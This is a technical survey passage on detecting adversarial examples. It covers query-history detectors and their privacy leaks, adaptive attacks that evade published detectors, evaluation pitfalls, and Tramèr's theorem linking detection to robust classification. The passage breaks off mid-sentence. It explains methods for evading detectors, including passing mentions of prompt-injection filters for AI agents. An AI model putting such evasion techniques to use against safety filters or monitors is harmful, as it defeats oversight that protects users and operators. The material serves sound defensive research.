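A stateless detector can discard each input after checking it, but a stateful one must keep some record of past inputs. Chen and colleagues noted that storing users' images for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and their encoder allows the detector to store 256 numbers in place of each image. Those numbers still describe the image's content, however, so anyone who obtains them and the encoder can encode a photograph and check whether a user sent something similar.

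Blacklight's hashes hide more, because nobody can reverse a good hash function and a thief without the salt can't test guesses either. But the thief can still see which fingerprints overlap, and so learn that two users sent nearly the same picture.

The server's operator has the salt, as does a thief who steals it along with the store. Either can check whether a particular scan is in the store by computing its fingerprint. They can also guess the values in a window. A window of 20 values with six levels each has 6²⁰ possibilities, or about 3.7 million billion. At a billion hashes a second, trying them all would take about 42 days, and a single pass would cover every fingerprint made with that salt. Many windows would take much less time to guess, since one from an area of uniform colour has only 216 possibilities. With windows of 50 values, which Blacklight uses for ImageNet, trying every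 possibility would take far too long, but windows of uniform colour are just as easy to guess.

A complete search would recover roughly 28% of a CIFAR-10 picture's values, because the fingerprint keeps only 50 windows. The values would be accurate only to the nearest band, and the hashes don't record where each window belongs. Even so, they could be enough to recognise a distinctive picture.

Rejections from a shared store also leak information, because a client whose first query is rejected learns that someone else recently sent a close copy of that picture. For medical scans, this could reveal that a particular patient's scan had already been submitted. Keeping a separate history for each client avoids this leak but leaves the detector open to attacks spread across many accounts.

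### How long to keep them

Li and colleagues suggest clearing the store and changing the salt about once a day. If the operator also destroys the old salt, stolen copies of old fingerprints become much harder to guess. But an attacker can stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues found that the fastest attack needed 1,092 resets on average. For Chen and colleagues' detector, the best disguised attack would have to wait out the storage period 97 times if the attacker used one account and knew when to stop. The waiting time grows in proportion to the storage period:

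| Storage period | Wait, Chen and colleagues' detector | Wait, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 days | 46 days |
| 24 hours | 97 days | 3 years |
| 100 hours | 404 days | 12 years |

Keeping data for only an hour would protect users better but would make waiting practical for a patient attacker. These figures apply to attackers who wait for the store to clear, which Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Blacklight didn't need to do.

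### When the queries are encrypted

Secure encryption mixes fresh randomness into every message, so encrypting the same picture twice gives two unrelated results. A server that receives only encrypted pictures therefore can't tell near-copies from different images, even by hashing the encrypted data. If the classifier can still process the encrypted pictures, an attacker can run a query attack without the server noticing.

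If the client computed the fingerprint and sent it with the encrypted picture, a dishonest client could send a made-up fingerprint. Every client would also need the salt that Blacklight keeps secret from attackers.

The alternative is to compute the fingerprint under cryptographic protection and reveal only whether it matches. Many methods for doing this require extra work for every AND operation on hidden bits. Li and colleagues suggest SHA-3, which takes 38,400 of these operations per hash, so hashing all 3,053 windows takes about 117 million for one small picture. They report that moving the window ten values at a time instead of one has little effect on detection, which would reduce the number to about 12 million. The protocol would still have to select the top 50 hashes and compare them with the store. Lee, Fang and Chang's test would also need the classifier's probabilities, which the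 server may not be allowed to see.

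## How detectors fare against attackers who know them

An adaptive evaluation measures how often an attacker who knows a detector can get past it. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker should design the attack only after the defender has completely specified the detector, and should get another turn if the defender changes it. The evaluation then works as follows:

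1. Choose a false-positive rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold so that the detector flags that share of clean inputs.
2. Give the attacker the classifier, the detector and the threshold.
3. For each clean input, search within distance r for an altered version that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.
4. Report the share of inputs for which the search succeeds.

A failed attack proves much less about a detector than a successful one, which shows that the detector can fail, because a better attack might have succeeded. A test is stronger if it runs several attacks and counts the detector as failing on an input when any of them works. If two attacks each succeed on 60% of inputs but never fail on the same one, an attacker who tries both will always succeed.

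### Ten detectors re-tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They considered three attackers. The first didn't know that the detector existed, and the second knew everything about it. The third knew the detector's design and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data.

Their attack looks for the smallest Euclidean change that works, so a useful detector should force that change to grow. With no detector, it averaged 2.05 on digits and about 0.17 on CIFAR-10. One of the ten detectors was the MMD test on pixels, which failed even against attackers who ignored it. These are the results for the other nine:

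| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Change needed with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier class added to the classifier | catches 98.5% (digits) | 10% larger (digits) |
| Separate network that reads the image | catches 98% (digits) | 13% larger (digits) |
| Network that reads activations | catches 81%, flags 28% of clean images (CIFAR-10) | 34% larger (CIFAR-10) |
| Rare patterns in the image | works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | no larger |
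| Classifier that ignores rare patterns | not tested | smaller than for an ordinary network (digits) |
| Rare patterns in activations | catches 62%, flags 37% of clean images (digits) | not tested |
| Kernel density | works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | 86% larger (digits) |
| Dropout | catches 75% (digits), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 80% larger (digits), about 5 times as large (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring | corrects 80% (digits) | no larger |

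The three detectors based on rare patterns use principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns ranked by how much they vary in the training data. Adversarial digits contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit, where clean pixels are almost always exactly 0 and ordinary attacks leave small positive values. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border.

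Discarding the low-ranked patterns made a simple network almost three times as hard to attack. But a convolutional network, the usual design for images, was more accurate and harder to attack than the defended simple network, even without a defence.

Kernel density detection failed on CIFAR-10 because, for 80% of the pictures, the adversarial version looked more typical of its assigned class than the original did of its own.

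The dropout detector held up best of the ten, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one they had not completely broken. It still detected 60% of the adversarial images from their first adaptive attack, but a redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the redesigned attack needed an average L2 change of about 1.1, which people still couldn't see. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is about five of the 256 levels per value.

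### Detectors that had already passed adaptive tests

Few developers ran adaptive tests in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether those tests were good enough. They selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially weakened all of them. Five of the thirteen reject suspicious inputs:

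| What the detector checks | Developers' result | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whether random noise shifts the scores (*The Odds are Odd*) | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected, classifier always wrong |
| Whether a generative classifier's probabilities are typical of the class | standard attacks never brought accuracy to 0% | 100% success on CIFAR-10, 90% on digits |
| Whether the start of a recording gives the same transcript when played alone | attack sometimes failed even with unlimited changes | 100% success |
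| Whether a network trained on adversarial inputs confirms the class | attacks failed on 30% of images, or 55% in a second version | attacks failed on 11%, or 37% |
| Whether predictions withstand noise and yet lie near a class boundary | 8.5% or 32% attack success in one setting | classifier always wrong on CIFAR-10, 0% detected |

The noise test shows how a detector can catch all the standard attacks and still be easy to evade. Its score rises if noise often changes the prediction or if the classifier is unusually confident. PGD keeps changing an image until the classifier's confidence is unusually high. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. The detector catches both kinds of image, but an attacker can avoid making either.

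Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images with scores like those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector with ten noise sources caught 10%, because combining more tests means making each one more lenient to keep the same false-positive rate. Once the attack also allowed for noise, detection fell to zero.

Of the five detectors, only the network trained on adversarial inputs remained partly effective. Its developers had tested it against an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes, although an attacker needs to raise only one. Correcting the attack cut the share of attempts that failed from 30% to 11% for one version of the detector and from 55% to 37% for the other, at a 5% false-positive rate. Further searching changed these figures by only about one percentage point, so they are probably close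 to accurate. An ordinary classifier trained on adversarial inputs, with no detector, stops more than 37% of attacks.

### Two conditions at once

Fooling a classifier and a detector together is harder than fooling either alone, and a poorly designed attack can make a detector look strong. Attackers usually add the two aims into one objective. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that such an attack can use up all the change it is allowed to make to an image on one aim. It may produce an image that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly. Their attack pursues only the aim that the image doesn't yet meet.

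They tested it on four detectors that nobody had broken. The honeypot detector plants weaknesses in the classifier during training and looks for inputs that exploit them. Dense-layer analysis trains a network on activations, and the sensitivity detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of an altered version. The last detector looks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, a technique from the search for hidden messages in images. With r = 0.01, the attack put this share of images in a randomly chosen wrong class without an alarm:

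| Detector | Original tests | New attack, 5% false positives | New attack, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At r = 8/255, the attack succeeded on every image against all four detectors at a 5% false-positive rate. On clean images, the honeypot detector's classifier was 87% accurate and the sensitivity detector's was 94% accurate. Even at a 50% false-positive rate, the honeypot detector would have stopped few of the attacks.

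The evidence against the detector that uses statistics of neighbouring pixels is less direct than the evidence against the others. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a small neural network as its final stage, because the original stage gave no usable gradient. They showed that the pixel statistics are easy to manipulate, but they didn't attack the published detector itself.

### How evaluations go wrong

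The oldest mistake is to test a detector only against fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the network reading activations caught 99% of inputs from simple attacks, but it did far worse against a stronger attack that also wasn't designed to evade it. Reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier detector is not much better. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They also found that automated tools can't replace designing an attack by hand. AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that their own attacks broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to many detectors.

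Another mistake is to report only the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Suppose one detector scores half of all adversarial inputs higher than every clean input and scores the other half just like clean ones. Its AUROC is 0.75, and at a 1% false-positive rate it catches about half the attacks. A second detector scores every adversarial input higher than 75% of clean inputs but lower than the remaining 25%. Its AUROC is also 0.75, but it catches no attacks until it flags a quarter of clean inputs.

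A high AUROC also doesn't show how well a detector will handle attacks outside the test. The sensitivity detector's developers reported an AUROC of at least 0.95 against every attack they tried, but Bryniarski and colleagues' attack evaded the detector every time at r = 8/255.

The hardest mistake to notice is testing with an attack that fails because its gradients are uninformative. Most attacks follow the gradient, so they stall where it is zero, erratic or badly scaled, even if adversarial inputs are close by. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier designed so that its outputs jump abruptly as the input changes. Its developers claimed 50% accuracy under attack for their best version, but an attack that averaged gradients over many nearby points reduced that accuracy to 0.16%.

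For the detector that checks for noise and nearby boundaries, the developers' attack code omitted a standard step that controls the size of each move. A change of objective that normally makes little difference raised the attack's success rate from 8.5% to 32%.

Some results are possible only if the attack is broken. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to r = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they can turn every picture into the same plain grey. A classifier gives that grey picture a single answer, which is right for only 10% of images if there are ten equally common classes. One of the thirteen defences had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at r = 0.5, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one.

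The advice from Carlini and Wagner, with additions from Tramèr and colleagues, amounts to a short set of rules for testing a detector:

1. Use strong attacks that take many steps, and treat the fast gradient sign method only as a first check.
2. Design an attack for this particular detector, and keep it simple enough that a failure can be explained.
3. Check that more steps and more starting points no longer improve the attack, and that it always succeeds once the attacker may make large enough changes.
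4. Report the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, including 1%.
5. Test on more than handwritten digits.
6. Publish the code. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 tests had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it.

Results also depend on how the detection threshold is set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tests detectors of instructions planted in text for AI agents. It sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same clean data it uses for the results, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) instead sets thresholds on one set of prompts and measures false positives on another. Carlini and Wagner expect that a defender would in practice need a false-positive rate well below 1%.

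### Secrecy, cost and randomness

The 2017 tests offer some evidence that attackers can succeed without full knowledge of a defence, which developers can argue real attackers rarely have. Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker half the training data and let the defender train on the other half. The attacker built a substitute for the defender's classifier, which had an outlier class. Adversarial digits made on the substitute fooled the real system 98% of the time. The average change was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither side used the defence.

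Both figures are about two and a half times the 2.05 that an attacker needs with full access to an undefended classifier. Hiding the classifier therefore made the attack noticeably harder, but adding the detector had almost no effect. Against kernel density, an attacker with 5% of the training data was as effective as one with full knowledge. These attackers still knew which type of detector they faced. A defender who also hides the detector type may do better for as long as it stays secret.

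Detectors often make attacks harder, but usually not by much. The speech detector increased the median size of an attack's largest change from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on one graphics processor to attack CIFAR-10 detectors, and a few hours for ImageNet. By contrast, Lee, Fang and Chang report that an adaptive attack had to add a lot of noise to evade their query-history detector. The greater obstacle may be the expert work of designing each attack, but other attackers can reuse that work.

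Randomness has the best supporting evidence, though the results are mixed. Dropout forced the attacker to find changes that worked on many versions of the network at once, and Carlini and Wagner considered this the most promising direction for research. Later detectors gained less from randomness. The honeypot detector ignored a random selection of neurons, and the speech detector cut recordings at random points, but attacks succeeded against both.

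Randomness can help the attacker. The generative classifier made so few random draws that it misclassified an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who kept resubmitting the same unaltered image would have a better than even chance of getting a wrong answer within 14 tries.

### Detectors published since 2025

Independent tests of the newest image detectors seem scarce, so most of the evidence comes from their developers. Yun and colleagues ran one of the more careful evaluations. They replaced steps that might block the gradient with smooth approximations, and also tried an attack that uses no gradients. They reported that their own detector did poorly, and these precautions make that result believable.

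Zhou and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on their own batch test, but it adds the scores for its two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, a method that Bryniarski and colleagues criticised. The first score is the classifier's total error over all the images, and the second is a single detection score for the whole set. With many images, the first may dominate the sum, which could make the detector look stronger than it is.

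Other developers do not establish how their detectors fare against attackers who know them. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes tests on familiar data, new data and new attacks, but the attacker has no access to the detector in any of them. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), on medical scans, argues that evading its detector is as hard as making an attack that withstands noise. Tramèr and colleagues made such attacks against the noise test in 2020, so that argument gives little assurance that the detector would be hard to evade.

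Some neighbouring problems have independent results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) re-tested defences against conspicuous patches that mislead programs for locating objects in pictures. Attackers with full knowledge easily got past one defence, SAC, but another, PAD, was largely unaffected. The paper's explanation is that removing the features PAD looks for also weakens the patch. If that holds against other attacks, PAD has the property a detector needs, which is that evading it weakens the attack.

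*RedHerring Attack* (2025) reverses the attacker's usual aim by altering text so that the classifier still labels it correctly but the detector raises an alarm. In its tests, the false-positive rates of three detectors reached 52%, 69% and 80%. An attacker could use this to make operators distrust the detector and switch it off.

Few of the defences that have best withstood adaptive tests are detectors. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) instead names training on adversarial inputs, which lowers accuracy on clean ones, and certified defences, which guarantee the right answer but typically only for changes too small for people to see. Filters for language-model prompts also seem to struggle against adaptive attacks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), retraining a detector on the attacks that had beaten it cut their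 success rate against one web-browsing agent from 91.5% to 0%, but raised the false-alarm rate from 1.1% to 38.9%.

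## Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Tramèr proved in 2022 that detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly are nearly equivalent tasks if computing time doesn't matter, although detection sounds much easier. Anyone with a detector that is robust at perturbation size r can build a classifier that is robust at r/2 and never rejects anything. Researchers know much more about how robust classifiers can be, so they can use this result to check a detector's published results without attacking it.

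### Counting failures

A classifier without a detector fails on a clean input x if it misclassifies x or any input within distance r of x. Its robust risk is the share of clean inputs on which it fails, and its robust accuracy is one minus that share. By Tramèr's definition, a classifier with a detector fails on x if it rejects or misclassifies x itself, or if it gives the wrong class to an altered input within r of x. Its robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs on which it fails in this sense. Both risks are worst-case measures, so a single successful alteration counts as a failure even if no known attack finds it.

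### From a detector to a classifier

The construction takes the finished system and changes only how it is used. Given an input z, which an attacker may have altered by up to r/2, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on z. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects z, search for any input within r/2 of z that the system accepts, and return the class of that input.
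3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

Suppose the original system succeeds on x at size r, and the attacker moves x to z, at most r/2 away. If the system accepts z, it gives the right class, because z is within r of x. If it rejects z, the search will find something, because x itself is within r/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find a different input w, but the direct distance from x to w can't exceed the distance by way of z. This is the triangle inequality:

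distance(x, w) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, w) ≤ r/2 + r/2 = r

So w is within r of x, where the original system gives the right class to everything it accepts. The new classifier therefore succeeds at r/2 wherever the original system succeeds at r. It also makes no more errors on clean inputs, since it returns the same class as the original system whenever that system accepts them.

For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, with a clean input of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. The system accepts anything within 1 of 0 as A and anything within 1 of 10 as B, and rejects the rest. An attacker has to move the input at 0 by 9 before the system accepts it as B, so the system is robust at r = 8. If the attacker moves it to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where the only accepted points are between 0 and 1 and belong to A, so it returns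 A.

At r = 10 this no longer works. The attacker can move the input to 5, and a search from 0 to 10 finds accepted points of both classes. But the detector isn't robust at r = 10 either, since the attacker can move the input to 9.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender encodes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver sees a word that is neither 000 nor 111 and can tell that an error occurred. If noise flips only one bit, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the closer codeword. The code therefore detects up to two errors but corrects only one, and the construction halves r in the same way.

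### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at r/2 yields a detector robust at r. The detector classifies an input z, then searches within r/2 of z for an input that the classifier puts in another class, and rejects z if it finds one. To evade the detector, an attacker starting from an input x must find a z within r of x where the classifier gives z and every input within r/2 of it the same wrong class. The point halfway between x and z is within r/2 of both, so it also gets the wrong class, which means the classifier is not robust on x at r/2.

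The halfway point exists for the usual distances between images, but not for every distance. If distance is the number of changed features and the attacker changes one, no input lies halfway between the original and the altered input. Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof doesn't cover such cases.

On the line, a classifier that separates A from B at 5 becomes a detector that rejects everything within 4 of that boundary, including an ordinary A at 2. In general, the detector rejects every clean input within r/2 of a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at r/2.

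That can be a large loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs with ordinary ones. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images, and 75.28% under attack at r = 8/255. Used as a detector for r = 16/255, it would reject at least the 18% of clean images that it classifies correctly only when they are not attacked.

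### Fourteen published detectors

Few developers report robust risk with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from the error rates they did publish:

robust risk with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + error on clean inputs

An input fails if the detector flags its clean version, the detector misses an attack on it, or the classifier gets the clean version wrong. Some inputs may fail for more than one reason, so the sum of the three rates can overstate the risk. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the rates were at most 20%, 19% and 5%. They add up to 44%, which means a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a Euclidean distance of r = 4. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached a robust accuracy of only 10% at r = 2.

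In 2019, Miller and colleagues published a detector whose results imply 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at r = 2.9. By the theorem, one could use this detector to build a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at r = 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. A change of 1.45 spread evenly over a picture alters each value by about 7 of the 256 levels.

The table shows this case and six others:

| Detector | Data | r | Accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at r/2 |
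|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | digits | 4.2, Euclidean | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, Euclidean | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9, Euclidean | at least 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per value | at least 80% | 44% |
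| Noise test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0, Euclidean | at least 67% | 54% |

Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr reviewed, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. He calls the implied robustness far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of the 12 but not all. For example, one ImageNet detector implied robustness of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

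Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr read their detection rates as claims about every attack within r, though some developers may have meant to claim less. But one of the most implausible results came from an adaptive test. The results for a detector of handwritten digits implied at least 74% robust accuracy at r = 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often turn one digit into another.

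The check can give reason to doubt a detector, but passing it is weak evidence that the detector is robust. Two detectors passed, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already reduced the detection rate of one of them, the noise test, to zero.

The same arithmetic applies to newer detectors. TRAIT, which compares copies of a classifier saved during training, caught 97.5% of PGD images at r = 8/255 with a 1% false-positive rate. If its classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong and no attack does better than PGD, its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 91.5%. That would imply a classifier with 91.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas the best one in Tramèr's comparison had 79%.

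### Today's best classifiers

Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make all the old claims plausible. The claim for the Mahalanobis detector implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and the claim for the detector based on a generative classifier implies 80% at 13/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy at the smaller size of 8/255, and that accuracy cannot rise as r grows.

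Another of the 14 detectors implies a classifier with 96% accuracy under attack for changes of 2/255. None of the 98 classifiers that Bunzel lists for changes of 8/255 gets more than 95.23% of clean images right, so none could reach 96% under attack for changes of any size.

The gap at r = 1.45 is harder to measure, because Bunzel's figures for Euclidean distance are for r = 0.5, where 20 classifiers have an average robust accuracy of 76%. Miller and colleagues' results imply about the same accuracy against changes nearly three times as large.

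Even 75.28% may be too high, because it was measured with AutoAttack rather than an attack designed for this classifier. The classifier uses a technique, applied after training, that suppresses small variations in the network's activations. When *MeanSparse* (2024) tested this technique on a smaller network, an attack designed around the technique reduced accuracy more than an ordinary attack.

### Certified defences

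For each input it certifies, a certified classifier provides a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can alter its answer, so its certified accuracy doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks used to test it. This also gives a practical version of Tramèr's converse. Instead of an impossibly long search around the input, the detector checks for a proof and rejects the input if there is none. It may reject some inputs unnecessarily, since a proof can fail even when the answer is stable.

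Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021, both for CIFAR-10. The classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, so the theorem predicts that a detector could reach 39% at 8/255. The 2021 detector reached 37%. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

The close match supports the idea that detectors can handle changes about twice as large as classifiers can. But the evidence is only two comparisons between one pair of systems, and Tramèr gives a reason not to expect a match in general. Unlimited computing time would clearly help certification, because a program could check every possible altered image.

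### Whether computing time matters

The classifier in Tramèr's construction is far too slow to use. With changes of up to 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ possible pictures to search. Gradient methods could search much faster, but they might miss the accepted input that the proof relies on.

A detector's developer could therefore argue that the theorem proves very little, since a slow robust classifier may be possible even if no fast one is. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust. Researchers have proved for one artificial task that robustness requires more training data, however much computing power is available. Training on adversarial inputs can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones, which also suggests that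 computing power is not the main limit. The construction needs no data beyond what went into the detector, so if the detector's results are right, the same data is enough for a very robust classifier, which would be a major discovery.

This is a strong reason to doubt the detector, but not a proof that it fails. Tramèr acknowledges that for some artificial tasks, finding a robust classifier is computationally hard even though one exists. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for such a task.

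Limits that hold regardless of computing time do carry over to detectors. If no classifier can reach a given accuracy at size r, then no detector can reach it at 2r. The paper prints r/2 instead of 2r, but that much stronger claim doesn't follow from the theorem.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that detection is equivalent to "mitigation", in which the defender may give a corrected answer. The equivalence holds for fast programs and puts no limit on the size of the change to the input. However, their mitigating defender may also flag an input instead of answering it correctly, so a detector already counts as a mitigating defence if it returns the original classifier's answer along with its flag. The result doesn't show how to turn a fast detector into a fast classifier that must always answer.

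For the other direction, their detector raises an alarm when the corrected answer differs from the original. This works for classification because each input has only one right class. But when a program generates text, two different answers may both be good. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

### Attacks without a proper distance

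The proof works only for distances that obey the triangle inequality, and the size of an adversarial patch doesn't obey it. Suppose an attacker puts a patch 5 pixels wide in the top left corner of a 32 × 32 picture, and the search then changes a patch of the same size in the bottom right corner. A single patch covering both changes would have to be 32 pixels wide, which is more than 5 + 5. A detector that is robust to patches 10 pixels wide could still fail on that picture, so the theorem doesn't apply to patch detectors.

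One-way changes cause a similar problem. Biggio and colleagues' attacker could add keywords to a PDF but not remove them. The search has to remove keywords to get back to the original file, but it may remove ones the attacker didn't add. It can then reach a file the attacker could never have made, and the detector's robustness doesn't extend to such files.

### Batches and query histories

Tramèr's definition requires a decision on each input, so it doesn't cover a test that accepts or rejects a whole batch. It also assumes that the decision depends only on the current input. A detector that stores queries can reject an image because of earlier queries, so it may stop an attacker's search even if it would accept the final image by itself. But if the attacker sends only that image, the stored history is fixed, so the decision depends only on the image and the theorem applies.

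Seeing many test inputs at once can help in other ways. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes Rejectron, an algorithm that receives labelled training data and a set of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have changed in any way. Rejectron looks for other classifiers that agree with the trained one on the training data but disagree with it on the test inputs. It accepts only the test inputs on which all these classifiers agree with the trained one. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, its error rate and its rejection rate for clean inputs are both at most √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the type of classifier is. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is 1%. For a large neural network, d can be so high that the bound is useless.

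*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines access to the whole test set with Tramèr's way of turning a classifier into a detector. Its theorem, for two classes, requires that some classifier be perfectly robust at 2r/3, while an earlier result for systems that have access to the test set but can't reject inputs requires 2r. On the same data, the combination can therefore tolerate changes three times as large. However, the paper's learning method may fail to find a suitable classifier even when one exists, because it has access only to the altered inputs, not their originals.

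They also built a practical version, which had 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier. That comparison favours their system, because it can reject altered images and the older classifier can't. The fairer comparison, by Tramèr's theorem, is with a classifier at r = 4/255, where the best already had 79% robust accuracy. But the practical system runs at a usable speed, unlike the detector that could be built from that classifier using the theorem.

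### When rejection has a cost

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector succeeds whenever it rejects an altered input, even if the alteration is tiny. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that this can make a detector look more useful than it is. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over, even though a good classifier could have read the sign.

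CCAT, for example, is a detector that rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is low. On handwritten digits at r = 0.4, it had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less, about five of the 256 grey levels, made it reject the image.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues therefore count the rejection of small changes as a failure. Let a be the fraction of r up to which the system must still give the right class. For two classes, they analyse a detector that rejects everything within some distance t of the classifier's boundary. To fool it, an attacker has to cross the boundary and go a further t beyond it, so the original must lie within r − t of the boundary. To make it reject a small change, the attacker needs an original within ar + t. The two distances are equal when t = (1 − a)r/2, and the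 classifier must then be robust at

(1 + a)r/2

With a = 0, this is r/2, as in Tramèr's converse. If the system must correctly classify changes up to r/4, the classifier has to be robust at 0.625r. If it must correctly classify changes up to r/2, the classifier has to be robust at 0.75r. With a = 1, the classifier must be robust at r, and the option to reject gives no advantage. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues also show that, for some data, no detector can do better than this bound.

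## Who must not see the inputs, and the tools for hiding them

All the detectors described so far read their inputs in the clear. A data owner who can't allow that has several cryptographic tools to choose from, but which of them helps depends on where the attacker is. Four situations cover most cases:

| Situation | Who attacks | Who is protected | Who learns the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest owner screens inputs from outsiders | An outside sender | The owner's data from the detector's supplier, and the detector from the owner | The owner, the supplier or both |
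| A client sends a private input to a classifier | The client | The input from the server, and the model from the client | The server, so that it can refuse, and usually the client |
| Several owners pool their data | One of the owners | Each owner's data from the others | Whoever runs the pooled system, often all the owners |
| A third party tests data for two others | Whoever produced the suspect data | Both data sets from the third party and from each other | Whoever asked for the test |

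Email is an example of screening by an honest owner. *Pretzel* (Gupta, Fingler and colleagues, 2016) describes a spam filter for messages that only the sender and recipient can read. The recipient decrypts a message and then screens it jointly with the mail provider, which never sees the text. The recipient wants the filter to work, so if the provider handed it over, the recipient could be trusted to run it locally without any cryptography. The protocol is needed only because the provider wants to keep the filter's parameters secret. However, a spammer can open an account too, and Gupta and colleagues accept that a dedicated party can infer the model.

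In private inference, the server does not see the client's input and the client does not see the server's model. The encryption that protects an honest patient's scan also hides an adversarial one, and researchers have measured attacks by clients on such systems. A malicious client can't be trusted to run the detector, because it could ignore the alarm. The server has to run the detector inside the protocol, run it on hardware that neither side controls, or require the client to prove that the input passed.

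When several owners pool data, the attacker is one of them, and the others can't inspect what it contributed. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes two checks for joint training. One retrains the model without each owner's data in turn and flags an owner if the model is much better without their data. This takes 20 extra training runs for 20 owners, and it misses backdoors because they barely affect ordinary accuracy. The other check makes each owner commit to its data at the start, which prevents anyone from swapping data later but doesn't stop an owner from committing to bad data. Both checks target poisoning, but a commitment has the same weakness when owners pool inputs for classification.

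*On the Statistical Detection of Adversarial Instances over Encrypted Data* (Sheikhalishahi, Nateghizad and colleagues, 2019) describes testing by a third party. A mail server supplies a suspect's emails, the police supply harmless emails for comparison, and a data server runs an MMD test on the two encrypted sets. A separate party holds the decryption key. The emails stay private only if the data server and the key holder do not collude, because together they could decrypt everything.

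### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues use Paillier's scheme, a form of homomorphic encryption that supports addition. The key holder picks two prime numbers and publishes their product N. To encrypt a number m, anyone can pick a random number u that shares no factor with N and compute

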